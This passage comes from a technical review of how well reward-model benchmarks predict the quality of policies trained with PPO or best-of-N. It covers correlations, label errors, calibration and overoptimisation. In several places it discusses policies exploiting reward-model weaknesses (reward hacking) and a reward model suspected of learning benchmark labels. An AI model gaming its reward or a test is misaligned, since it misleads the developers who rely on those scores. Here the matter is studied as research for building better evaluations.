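Malik and colleagues reduced this risk by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate answer in each Factuality item. They discarded the about 30% of items on which it disagreed with GPT-4o. They also checked every Safety item by hand. The high rate of disagreement suggests that labels from GPT-4o alone would have been much less reliable.

But two judges from different companies can make the same mistakes. Gehrmann had several language models decide whether summaries were supported by their source articles, using 7,793 examples that people had labelled. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 89% of the examples, although the judges he tested matched the human labels on only 70% to 74%.

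If both models matched the human labels 72% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree on only about 60% of the examples. They agree on 89%, so when one differs from the human label, the other does too about 80% of the time. Some of these shared differences may be errors in the labels, since human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Still, Gehrmann concludes that the two models respond to similar features. A developer who labels the benchmark with one and grades the policies with the other would therefore remove only part of the shared preference.

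Gehrmann therefore recommends that researchers who build reward models and those who build evaluation metrics share their methods, but that neither tool replace the other. If a developer trains a policy against one model and grades it with a very similar one, the policy can get a high grade by exploiting a weakness both models have.

### Choosing checkpoints with the outcome tests

In their PPO experiment, Malik and colleagues chose each reward model's best checkpoint using the same nine tests they reported as the outcome. Choosing the best of many noisy results inflates every reward model's score, and does so more for reward models with more checkpoints.

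If the noise in each checkpoint's average is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 5 equally good checkpoints will score about 0.6 points too high, and the best of 20 about 0.9. The difference of 0.3 to 0.4 points is about as large as the standard deviation among the policies trained with the nine good matched reward models. Checkpoints from the same run share some of their noise, so the real effect is probably smaller.

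If the number of checkpoints is unrelated to benchmark scores, differences in that number add noise to the measure of final quality and lower its correlation with the benchmark. If researchers instead try more settings for reward models they consider promising because of their benchmark scores, the correlation rises because the scores have influenced the outcome. The same thing happens when supervisors rate recruits after seeing their test scores.

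This can't explain why the highest-scoring reward models trained poor policies. Malik and colleagues did extra runs with a smaller KL penalty, which gave those reward models more chances to train a good policy, yet the gap remained. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the checkpoint with one set of prompts and reporting its results on another.

### What automatic checks leave out

A program that checks answers gives no credit for confident prose, so it avoids many of the preferences that people and language models share. It can still reward formatting by accident. If a mathematics checker accepts 7/4 but not 1¾, a reward model can do well by favouring answers written in the expected form. If the benchmark and the outcome test use the same checker, their correlation rises even though the mathematics hasn't improved. Frick and colleagues avoided this problem in PPE's MATH items by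 using a symbolic solver that treats the two forms as equal.

Developers who rely only on automatic checks also miss more of what makes an answer good. IFEval can check whether an answer follows certain instructions, but not whether it is useful or pleasant to read. A developer of a general assistant therefore still needs people or a language model to judge some of the answers, which can bring in preferences shared with the benchmark.

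## What do the benchmark scores measure?

Benchmark builders claim that accuracy measures how well a reward model recognises better answers. Developers planning a training run need to know how useful its scores will be as a training signal. A reward model can be good at recognising better answers but provide a poor training signal, or the reverse.

### Recognising better answers and training a policy

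Recognizing the better answer depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two reward models both score the better answer higher in the same 75% of pairs. In every pair, the first model's scores differ by 1.1 points, which means 75% confidence under the Bradley-Terry formula, and the second model's differ by 4.6 points, which means 99%. The models are equally accurate, but only the first is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The second model's score differences are about four times as large, so using it in PPO has the same effect as using the first with about a quarter of the KL penalty.

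Gehrmann points out that benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 ignore calibration and suggests that this could help explain why their scores don't correlate well with training results. RewardBench 2's Ties domain does test more than the order of a reward model's scores, but multiplying all of those scores by ten wouldn't change the result of either of its two tests, so it can't detect scores that are too large or too small overall.

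A reward model's usefulness also depends on the policy it is used to train, as the mismatched reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed. But a fixed benchmark gives a reward model the same score whatever the policy.

### Do the benchmarks agree?

Across the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for PPO, the correlations between pairs of benchmarks range from 0.89 to 0.98. The three very poor reward models raise these correlations, as they did the correlations with policy quality. The next table, calculated from the published scores, excludes those three and covers the 14 reward models that score above 45 on RewardBench 2.

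| | RM-Bench | PPE, automatically checked | RewardBench | PPE, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| RM-Bench | | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| PPE, automatically checked | | | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| RewardBench | | | | 0.26 |

The lowest correlation, 0.26 across 14 reward models, has a 95% interval from −0.31 to 0.70. The correlation across all 17 is 0.94, and range restriction explains much of the difference. Thorndike's formula for range restriction, used in reverse, predicts 0.63 for the 14, which is within the interval. The two reward models trained only on Skywork's pairs account for much of the remaining gap between 0.63 and 0.26. Without them, the correlation is 0.50.

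The human votes correlate at 0.47 on average with the other four sets of scores, which correlate at 0.78 on average with one another. The two halves of PPE come from the same builders but correlate at only 0.63, while the automatically checked half correlates at 0.87 with RM-Bench. One plausible reason is that "better" means what people like in the human votes and what is correct in the other scores.

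Weak agreement doesn't make the human votes a bad benchmark. Among these 14 reward models, they were the best predictor of best-of-16 results.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper by developers of reward models, compares RewardBench with seven newer benchmarks. RewardBench scores correlated positively with scores on the others overall, but as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on the other benchmarks could rise, fall or stay the same. Of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data. The top 20 therefore provide much less independent evidence than 20 unrelated models would.

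### How much of the score is general ability?

A benchmark might mostly measure how capable a reward model's base model was. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of the base model by training reward models from 40 chat models (494 million to 10.3 billion parameters) on the same preference data.

The reward models' RewardBench scores correlated at 0.8 or more with their base models' results on several ordinary language model tests, so each of these tests explained at least 64% of the variance in RewardBench scores. This share is probably lower on a public leaderboard, where reward models also differ in their training data.

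The ordinary tests were less useful for finding the best base models, because their top few models often differed from RewardBench's. Ahrabian and colleagues combined the number of parameters with results on four tests: two of coding, one of safety and one of following instructions. This increased the overlap with RewardBench's top five to ten by 18% on average, compared with using the single test that had the highest correlation.

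Model size doesn't explain all the differences in scores either. A reward model built on the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9 on RewardBench, while one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, which is the same model after further training, scored 84.2.

*Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.83 between how well models solve math problems and how well they judge solutions. The paper compares eight open models' results on the MATH test with their scores on RewardMATH, a benchmark with one right and nine wrong solutions to each problem. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.30 to 0.97.

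Each of the eight scored a solution by the language model's confidence in the final answer, measured as the average probability it gave to the answer's tokens. None was a trained reward model. RewardMATH also draws its problems from the same source as the MATH test. A model that can solve a problem should usually be more confident in the right answer, so some correlation is almost guaranteed.

A capable base model isn't enough to make a reward model accurate. In the same paper, a trained reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right RewardMATH solution only 6.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Using the original model's confidence as the reward instead gave 27.1%.

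RewardBench 2 also seems to measure more than general ability. In the mathematics domain, the best reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6, ahead of those built on 70-billion-parameter models. Malik and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's strength in mathematics. Across the 18 combinations of base model and training data that they list, scores on Factuality and Focus are negatively correlated (−0.46, calculated from the published scores). Two reward models can therefore have the same overall score but different strengths.

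A developer also needs to know whether the benchmark score predicts policy quality better than size and general ability alone. All 17 reward models in the PPO experiment had 8 billion parameters, so size can't explain the 0.72 correlation between benchmark score and policy quality. The experiment didn't test how much the score improves on a prediction from the base model's general ability.

### Style, wording and familiar answers

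In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) compared six dedicated reward models with 108 other models on seven benchmarks. Relative to their own average, the reward models did better on preference benchmarks, especially RewardBench 2 and the safety items in RM-Bench, and worse on multiple-choice mathematics questions. The differences were modest, typically 0.2 to 0.5 of a standard deviation in ability across all the models.

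Land and Bikel interpret this as reward models specialising in stylistic preference over factual knowledge. Unfamiliar formats could also explain the result, as Land and Bikel partly acknowledge. Reward models usually learn to compare full answers, so they may misrank short multiple-choice options even when they would correctly rank full answers about the same facts.

Small changes in wording can also affect a reward model's scores. A 2025 benchmark called reWordBench adds typos and paraphrases to RewardBench's items, and Malik and colleagues cite it as evidence that reward models are surprisingly brittle. If a paraphrase changes which response scores higher, accuracy on the original wording overstates how reliably the reward model identifies the better response. A policy might also learn to exploit the wording that the reward model favours.

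Malik and colleagues found another irrelevant influence, a preference for answers from a reward model's own base model. They collected eight language models' answers to 977 prompts and had reward models with different bases rank them. Because some answers may have been better than others, the researchers compared how the reward models ranked the same answers. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and those built on Qwen and Tulu showed the same pattern. The effect was slight but remained when the researchers compared reward models with the same training data.

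This preference could distort a benchmark if most of the better answers came from one model. RewardBench 2 reduces the risk by using answers from 20 models. All four answers to each of its instruction-following items come from the same model, so a general preference for that model can't decide the result. The automatically checked half of PPE also compares answers from the same model.

The same preference that distorts the measurement of recognition may do less harm during training. If a reward model gives every answer from the policy an extra half point, the differences between those answers stay the same, so the preference can have almost no effect on training.

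### What the benchmarks leave out

Some of the mistakes in RewardBench 2 are easier to recognise than those a policy naturally makes. For the Factuality domain, Malik and colleagues took some wrong answers from ordinary model output and produced others by telling a model to make subtle errors. Reward models scored lowest on the domain when all the wrong answers were natural, but using only those would have left too few items. The final version therefore contains both kinds, with slightly more of the deliberate errors. The lower scores on natural mistakes support Frick and colleagues' objection to deliberately spoiled answers.

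The Safety domain excludes subjective matters, underspecified requests and requests that treat the model as human. Malik and colleagues left these out because people disagree about how a model should respond to them. Leaving them out makes the labels easier to defend, but a general assistant will still receive such requests, and its reward model will have to score the answers.

None of the six domains in RewardBench 2 specifically covers long conversations or agent tasks, such as using a website. Researchers have built separate benchmarks for web agents, answers based on retrieved documents, and languages other than English. A developer building a model for one of these uses should give little weight to a general score unless the specialised benchmark gives a similar result.

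A fixed benchmark can't include the answers that a new policy will write late in PPO training. Taking answers from many models helps only partly, because those models weren't trained to exploit the reward model being tested.

### Errors in the answer key

Occasional random errors in the labels wouldn't change a ranking much. If 5% of the labels in a benchmark of answer pairs were reversed at random, reward models with true accuracies of 80% and 90% would score 77% and 86% on average, so their order would stay the same and the gap would shrink by only a point. The errors matter more for scores near the top of the scale. A perfect reward model would score 95% on this benchmark, so a higher score would suggest that a model was matching some of the wrong labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a paper on human preference data, notes that the leaders on RewardBench already score above 95%.

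Systematic errors do more damage than random ones because they favour some reward models over others. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, GPT-4 labelled some of RewardBench's Chat Hard items, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

Land and Bikel looked for errors with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the properties of questions together. In their version, the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ agrees with an item's label is

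$$P = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Here $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates strong from weak models. The probability approaches $c$ for very weak models and $d$ for very strong ones. For a sound item, $d$ should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with $d=1$ and once with $d=0$, and flagged it if $d=0$ fitted better, which means stronger models were less likely to agree with the label.

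This analysis covered 19,164 items and flagged 874 of them. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong or debatable label, compared with 3% of the others. These figures suggest that about one item in 15 overall has such a label. That rate combines four preference benchmarks and three factual ones, so it may differ in any single benchmark.

The check on these labels wasn't fully independent. Labels were flagged when strong models disagreed with them, and GPT-5.4 then decided which were wrong by combining the judgements of several strong models. If strong models share a mistake, both the flag and the check will be wrong. Land and Bikel also inspected flagged items by hand, and some of the labels are clearly wrong. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the answer labelled better claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

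Many of the errors came from the rules used to build a benchmark. For example, RM-Bench pairs some short correct answers with long wrong ones. Land and Bikel found that the short answer could be so much less helpful that this outweighed the error in the long one. A reward model's preference for the long answer may then be reasonable, even though the benchmark counts it as a mistake.

Other errors came from older datasets, and benchmark builders sometimes copied one error into many new items. Some items had no single best answer, such as when two answers were nearly equivalent. RewardBench 2 reduces these problems by checking every mathematics and safety item by hand. In Focus, its largest domain, it checks the method of producing wrong answers but not every item.

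Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-scoring scalar model on RewardBench 2, agreed with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel detected as wrong in preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that the model's 40 million training pairs may have accidentally included benchmark material, or that its developers may have tuned it to the benchmarks, but the responses aren't enough to tell which.

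If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, this difference would add about 2 points to the model's score, which is less than its 4.1-point lead over the next scalar model in Malik and colleagues' table. But a reward model that has learned the benchmark's wrong labels has probably also learned some of its correct ones, and those would raise its score further.

### Methods from studies of other AI benchmarks

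Two 2026 studies tested the validity of general AI benchmarks, and researchers could use several of their methods on reward models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. They asked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure different concepts.

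Desai and colleagues found that rankings on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with one another. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly, although the researchers note that safety may have several separate parts. When they estimated the effects of shared concept and shared format together, shared format was the stronger predictor of agreement between benchmarks.

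Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied 96 configurations of recent models on 12 benchmarks, four of which were meant to represent paid professional work. A structural test, which looks for groups of benchmarks that vary together, found one general factor and no separate factor for professional work. But in a predictive test, three factors explained 81% of the variance in a held-out professional benchmark, while the average of the other benchmarks explained 77%. The three factors predicted better only with linear methods, and they predicted worse than the average with methods based on decision trees. Zhu recommends using both kinds of test, because a benchmark can contain extra information without forming a group of its own.

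The relabelling test that Desai and colleagues used would be easy to adapt to reward model benchmarks. It takes a benchmark's average correlation with benchmarks of another concept, ignoring signs, and subtracts its average correlation with others of its own concept. If the safety part of RM-Bench correlated at 0.7 with the mathematics parts of other reward model benchmarks and at 0.6 with their safety parts, the result would be 0.1, a sign that the safety score may mostly reflect general ability. To estimate uncertainty, Desai and colleagues resampled whole model families instead of single models. A test of reward models should do the same, because many of them share a base model.

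Researchers could also compare the effects of format and concept, for example by checking whether benchmarks based on human votes agree mainly with one another. Another test from Desai and colleagues uses results on individual items to check whether one shared ability predicts held-out results on two benchmarks as well as a separate ability for each does. Stanford AIMS Lab's results for 188 systems would provide half the data for a comparison with RewardBench 2.

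To separate what a benchmark specifically measures from general progress, Zhu adjusted for release date rather than model size, which developers of frontier models rarely publish. Many reward models have a known size, so researchers could adjust for size directly, as Kearns did for general language models. Zhu reports that Kearns's adjustment lowered the average correlation between test scores from 0.64 to 0.48.

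Land and Bikel applied item response theory to reward model benchmarks, but only six of their 114 models were dedicated reward models, too few to show which abilities vary separately among reward models. A larger study would need little computing time. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes to run on a typical 8-billion-parameter model, so testing 100 such models one after another would take about 13 hours. Such a study could show what kinds of recognition the benchmarks measure, but finding out whether they make a reward model more useful would require training policies.

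## Do other measures predict final quality better than accuracy?

In individual experiments, several other measures have predicted final quality better than accuracy did, but the evidence for each is too limited to justify replacing accuracy. Most reward model benchmarks still use accuracy, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

Each row of the next table comes from a different experiment, so the correlations in one row aren't directly comparable with those in another.

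| Measure | What it needs beyond an ordinary benchmark | Reward models tested | Correlation with final quality | Correlation for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five answers per prompt | More labelled answers | 10 | 0.66 to 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Weaker domains only | Nothing | 9 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Reward variance | Answers from the policy | 6 | 0.83 | −0.28 |
| Harm-aware accuracy | Answers from the policy | 13 | Below 0.4 | Usually lower |
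| Degree of overoptimisation | About 1,000 answers from the policy to each problem | 14 | Above 0.84, ignoring sign | Weak |
| Fidelity | Written reasons for each label, and a model to compare them | 7 | 0.92 to 0.96 | 0.22 to 0.38 |

The choice of agreement measure can also make a benchmark look more predictive. Ma and colleagues report an NDCG of 0.93 between their benchmark's ranking of six reward models and the PPO results. NDCG comes from search engine research and gives most weight to the top of a ranking. The ordinary rank correlation for the same six models is 0.37. Two older benchmarks have rank correlations of only 0.03 and 0.14 with the PPO results but score 0.66 and 0.70 on NDCG. Because a nearly uninformative benchmark can score about 0.7, an NDCG of 0.93 is much less impressive than a correlation of 0.93.

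### More answers per prompt

Wen and colleagues extended their simulation by giving each prompt five answers instead of two. With two answers, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.642 with PPO results. With five, accuracy over all ten possible pairs had a correlation of 0.671, and the best of the other measures had 0.688. For best-of-N sampling, the corresponding correlations were 0.635, 0.656 and 0.677.

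All these correlations are based on ten reward models. The 95% interval is about 0.02 to 0.90 for a correlation of 0.64 and 0.11 to 0.92 for one of 0.69, so the experiment doesn't show that the gain would recur with other reward models.

There is also little reason to think that a rank correlation predicts quality better than accuracy on the same five answers. Kendall's τ, one of the measures that Wen and colleagues tried, is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total number of pairs. If $a$ is the accuracy over all pairs, then $\tau = 2a - 1$. Apart from rare ties, the two measures must rank reward models the same way, so they should predict PPO results equally well. But the published figures are 0.686 for Kendall's τ and 0.671 for accuracy. This 0.015 gap must come from how the researchers sampled or computed the two measures, and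 it is almost as large as the 0.017 gap between accuracy and the best measure.

The best measure has a serious drawback too. It is Chatterjee's ξ, which puts the $N$ answers in order of true quality and looks at how much the reward model's ranks $R_i$ jump from one answer to the next:

$$\xi = 1 - \frac{3\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}|R_{i+1}-R_i|}{N^2-1}.$$

If a reward model ranks five answers perfectly, the ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the jumps between consecutive ranks add up to 4, and ξ is 0.5. Ranking them in exactly the wrong order gives the same total and the same ξ, so a developer who relied on ξ alone could choose a reward model with reversed preferences.

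Labelling more answers costs money, so Wen and colleagues also compared benchmarks with the same total number of answers. Adding answers per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the benchmark grew. They then fixed the number of comparisons that annotators make, and simulated annotators who picked the better answer 88% of the time when two answers differed by one point of gold reward. With the number of comparisons fixed, more answers per prompt still helped to predict best-of-N results, but did not help significantly for PPO.

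Calibration error predicted PPO results poorly, with a correlation of only 0.063. This is weak evidence against Gehrmann's suggestion that benchmarks predict training poorly because they ignore calibration. The runs had no KL penalty, so the size of the scores mattered less than it does in most training.

### Scoring the weaker domains

Average accuracy can hide a weakness that a policy later exploits. Suppose one reward model has accuracies of 80%, 80% and 50% in three domains, and another has 70% in all three. Both average 70%, but a policy trained against the first might earn high rewards for bad answers in the third domain.

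Frick and colleagues reached their correlation of 0.80 by emphasising the weaker categories. This requires no new measurements, only a different summary of results that a benchmark already produces. The improvement over the 0.77 for accuracy is tiny, though, and with nine reward models the interval for 0.80 runs from 0.29 to 0.96.

The lowest of several scores is also noisier than their average. If a reward model is equally good in seven domains and each score has a standard error of 3 points, its lowest score will on average be about 4 points too low. If the same domain is hardest for nearly every reward model, the weakest-domain score is just the score in that domain, which may have few items. Comparing each reward model's score in a domain with the typical score for that domain would avoid this second problem, but the lowest score would still be noisy.

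### Using the policy's own answers

Developers can measure reward variance without labels by sampling a few answers to each prompt from the policy, scoring them with the reward model and calculating how much the scores vary. Reward variance predicted early progress better than accuracy did in Razin and colleagues' first experiment, but a reward model that scores at random also has high variance, so developers still need to check whether the scores are right. They also have to put different reward models' scores on a common scale before comparing their variance.

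Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, tried to combine accuracy with information about the policy. They argue that some errors are harmless and others help. In one of their simulations, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and all other answers have −1. The policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one. When it trains on the true rewards, it first learns to give the mediocre answer almost every time, then hardly improves for a long while. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves straight to the best answer, even though this error would lower the reward model's accuracy.

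Their proposed measure, harm-aware accuracy, excludes errors that are unlikely to matter. An item counts as a success if the better answer outscores every worse one, as in ordinary accuracy, or if every worse answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt, because training generally doesn't push a policy towards answers that score below its average. Suppose the policy's average score is 1.0, and the reward model gives the better answer 0.2 and the worse one 0.6. The item is a failure under ordinary accuracy but a success under harm-aware accuracy. If the worse answer had scored 1.4, the item would be a failure under both.

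The measure therefore depends on which answers the benchmark uses. If they are much weaker than the policy's, nearly all of them will score below the policy's average, and every reward model will get close to 100%.

Shang and colleagues trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each. They used RLOO, as Razin and colleagues did, and averaged three runs. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and it usually led to a better choice of reward model. But every correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.78.

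Range restriction can't easily explain such low figures, since the researchers chose reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. Measurements on RewardBench 2 predicted the results much less well than measurements on examples from the training prompts. Shang and colleagues suspect that there is a limit to what any measure can achieve if it only takes into account which answers are better, and not by how much.

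### Measuring overoptimisation directly

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measured how far a reward model's scores drift from true quality as selection gets stronger. They did this for 14 public reward models on mathematics problems, with best-of-N sampling up to N = 1,024. For each reward model, they fitted one curve to true quality, $f$, and one to the reward model's own score, $g$, as functions of the distance $d$ from the starting policy. The degree of overoptimisation is the area between the curves as a share of the area under $f$:

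$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(d)-g(d)|\,\mathrm{d}d}{\int_0^k f(d)\,\mathrm{d}d},$$

where $k$ is the largest distance measured. As an invented example, let $f(d) = d(1-0.3d)$, $g(d) = d(1-0.1d)$ and $k = 2$. At the largest distance, the reward model's score has risen by 1.6 but true quality by only 0.8, and γ is 0.44. A perfect reward model would have a γ of 0.

In PPO, γ explained more than 70% of the variance in the policies' mathematics results, a correlation of at least 0.84, ignoring sign. With 14 reward models, the confidence interval for a correlation of 0.84 is 0.56 to 0.95. γ also closely matched best-of-64 results on the same problems, but this is weaker evidence because γ comes from best-of-N sampling on those problems, which makes the two nearly the same measurement.

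The main computational burden is scoring 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems, or 512,000 answers per reward model. At the speed that Malik and colleagues report for RewardBench 2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model would need roughly a working day. That is a lot of computation for a benchmark, but it may be small compared with a training run, and a developer can reuse the same answers for every reward model.

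Kim and colleagues then looked for a benchmark that could predict γ with less computation. They tried 16 designs, all based on mathematics problems. The next table shows the share of variance in γ that five of them explained when the policy was MetaMATH-Mistral-7B.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Variance in γ explained |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One from GPT-4 before preference training (RewardBench's design) | 3% |
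| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer in different styles | 21% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 92% |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 94% |

All five designs use accuracy, and the large differences between them come from the items. Human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens, while the rewritten ones averaged 407 and included steps that people had done in their heads. In RewardBench's design, a reward model could therefore lose accuracy just by preferring fully written-out solutions. An earlier paper from the same group, *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, likewise found that policy results were strongly linked to results on RewardMATH, which has nine wrong solutions per problem, but only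 weakly linked to results on RewardBench.

RewardBench 2 already resembles the better designs, but its scores didn't identify the best of the good reward models in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment. Better test items therefore aren't enough to do this outside mathematics.

Kim and colleagues warn against treating γ as the final target. One design explained close to 90% of the variance in γ but 74% of the variance in PPO results, while another explained over 83% of the PPO variance. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the two PPO figures correspond to correlations of 0.86 and 0.91, and with only 14 reward models their confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

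### Checking the reasons behind a verdict

Generative reward models write out their reasoning, so researchers can also check whether it is sound. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that the soundness of the reasoning predicts training results far better than accuracy does. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer offers comfort and advice in a bulleted list, and the other gives a clinical explanation of anxiety. A reward model correctly prefers the first answer, but because the list is easy to scan, whereas the reference judgment prefers it because it shows empathy.

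Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness. Let $A$ be accuracy and $S$ the share of correct verdicts whose reasons don't match the reference. The fidelity score $F$ is the share of all items with both a correct verdict and matching reasons:

$$F = A(1-S).$$

They added reference reasons to three existing preference datasets: HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 (split into pairs and without Ties) and PPE's human votes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote them. For HelpSteer3, it combined human reviewers' comments. For the other two, it was given only which answer had won and had to explain why. Gemini 3 Pro also identified the deciding factors in each reference and checked whether the reward model had named them. Vague reasons, such as that one answer is more detailed, count as a failure.

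The case for fidelity began with two reward models that were almost equally accurate.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE's human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Spurious correctness on RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Spurious correctness on PPE's human votes | 36.9% | 62.4% |

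Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with PPO twice, once with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and once with RRM-32B. The reward model compared the policy's answer to each prompt with another model's answer. The policy earned +1 if its answer won and −1 if its answer lost or was much too long. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on a set of eight tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

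The policy received only the verdicts, so unsound reasons couldn't harm it directly, but they could still be a warning sign. A reward model that prefers the empathetic answer because it has bullet points will give the right verdict until the policy learns to put bullet points in cold answers. However, a model's written reasons may not be what produced its verdict, in which case fidelity would measure only the quality of its explanations.

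Lai and colleagues also trained new reward models from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The baseline models earned a reward for each correct verdict. The R-Align models earned one only if the verdict was correct and the reasons for it matched the reference. To save money, the researchers used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to compare the reasons. The next table shows the reward models' HelpSteer3 scores and the policies' average results. The starting policy averaged 53.9.

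| Reward model | Accuracy | Fidelity | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Baseline, 8B | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| R-Align, 8B | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Baseline, 14B | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| R-Align, 14B | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

The clearest evidence that fidelity predicts final quality better than accuracy comes from the two trained 8B models. Their HelpSteer3 accuracies differ by only 0.2 points, but the R-Align version has much higher fidelity and produced a policy that was 2.1 points better. The 14B models are a counterexample. Baseline training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy, lowered its fidelity, and slightly improved the resulting policy.

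### How much of the fidelity result depends on one reward model?

Lai and colleagues report that, across all their reward models, accuracy has a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with policy quality, and fidelity has a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. Most of the difference disappears when RRM-32B is excluded. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark and measure | All 7 reward models | Without RRM-32B (6) | Also without the R-Align models (4) |
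|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, accuracy | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| HelpSteer3, fidelity | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| RewardBench 2, accuracy | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| RewardBench 2, fidelity | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| PPE's human votes, accuracy | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| PPE's human votes, fidelity | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

With six reward models, fidelity still predicts final quality better than accuracy on all three benchmarks, but the intervals on HelpSteer3 overlap widely, at 0.31 to 0.99 for fidelity and 0.00 to 0.98 for accuracy. Without RRM-32B and the two models trained with R-Align, accuracy predicts better on all three. The four remaining models are far too few to show that accuracy is better, but they do show that fidelity's advantage comes entirely from one very poor reward model and two that Lai and colleagues trained to have high fidelity.

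The paper's results table omits the policy trained with RRM-32B. An average of about 54.8 for that policy is consistent with five of the six published correlations. The sixth, for RewardBench 2 fidelity, would be 0.89 instead of the published 0.92. Because 54.8 is slightly above the starting policy's 53.9, the policy may have collapsed from an earlier peak, or the figure may come from before it reached its lowest point.

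Accuracy didn't predict RRM-32B's collapse, and that failure shouldn't be ignored. But RRM-32B differs from the other six reward models in more than its reasoning. They all started from Qwen3 models, as the policy did, while RRM-32B is a larger model from a separate project. The collapse could also have come from a mismatch with the policy, like the one in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs.

Accuracy also varies little across the seven reward models, from 72.9% to 76.3% on HelpSteer3. This narrow range would weaken its correlation with final quality even if accuracy were a good predictor over a wider range. Fidelity varies more, from 30.6 to 54.0.

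The R-Align models learned from reasons written by Gemini 3 Pro, but the baseline models did not. Those reasons could have both made the R-Align models better reward models and raised their fidelity scores. In that case, R-Align would be a good training method, but a high fidelity score in some other reward model might be a weak predictor of final quality.

Gemini 3 Pro both writes and judges the reference reasons, which may also favour reward models that reason as it does. Its own spurious correctness is the lowest of all the models tested, at 1.6% to 5.6%. On PPE's human votes, it agrees with only 62.7% of the labels when it chooses for itself. For over a third of the items, it therefore wrote reasons for a verdict it wouldn't have given, and the voters may have had quite different reasons.

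Lai and colleagues checked the judge, Gemini, against human assessments of 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. Gemini's decisions reached an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is evidence that Gemini can compare two sets of reasons on that benchmark. The check didn't test whether the reference reasons are right, or cover the other two benchmarks.

A convincing replication would need a few dozen generative reward models not trained for fidelity, with a wide range of accuracies and several that share the policy's base model. People should write at least some of the reference reasons, and a model from another developer should compare the reward models' reasons with them. Each reward model would need more than one PPO run, since the gaps between these policies are mostly one or two points. Even then, the result would apply only to reward models that write out their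 reasons. Scalar reward models, including the one near the top of RewardBench 2, don't do this, so they have no fidelity score.

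## What study would show whether a benchmark predicts final quality?

A convincing study would train policies against several dozen reward models and check whether a developer using the benchmark would have chosen the right one. It would need several hundred training runs, but much smaller studies could answer parts of the question.

### Name the decision first

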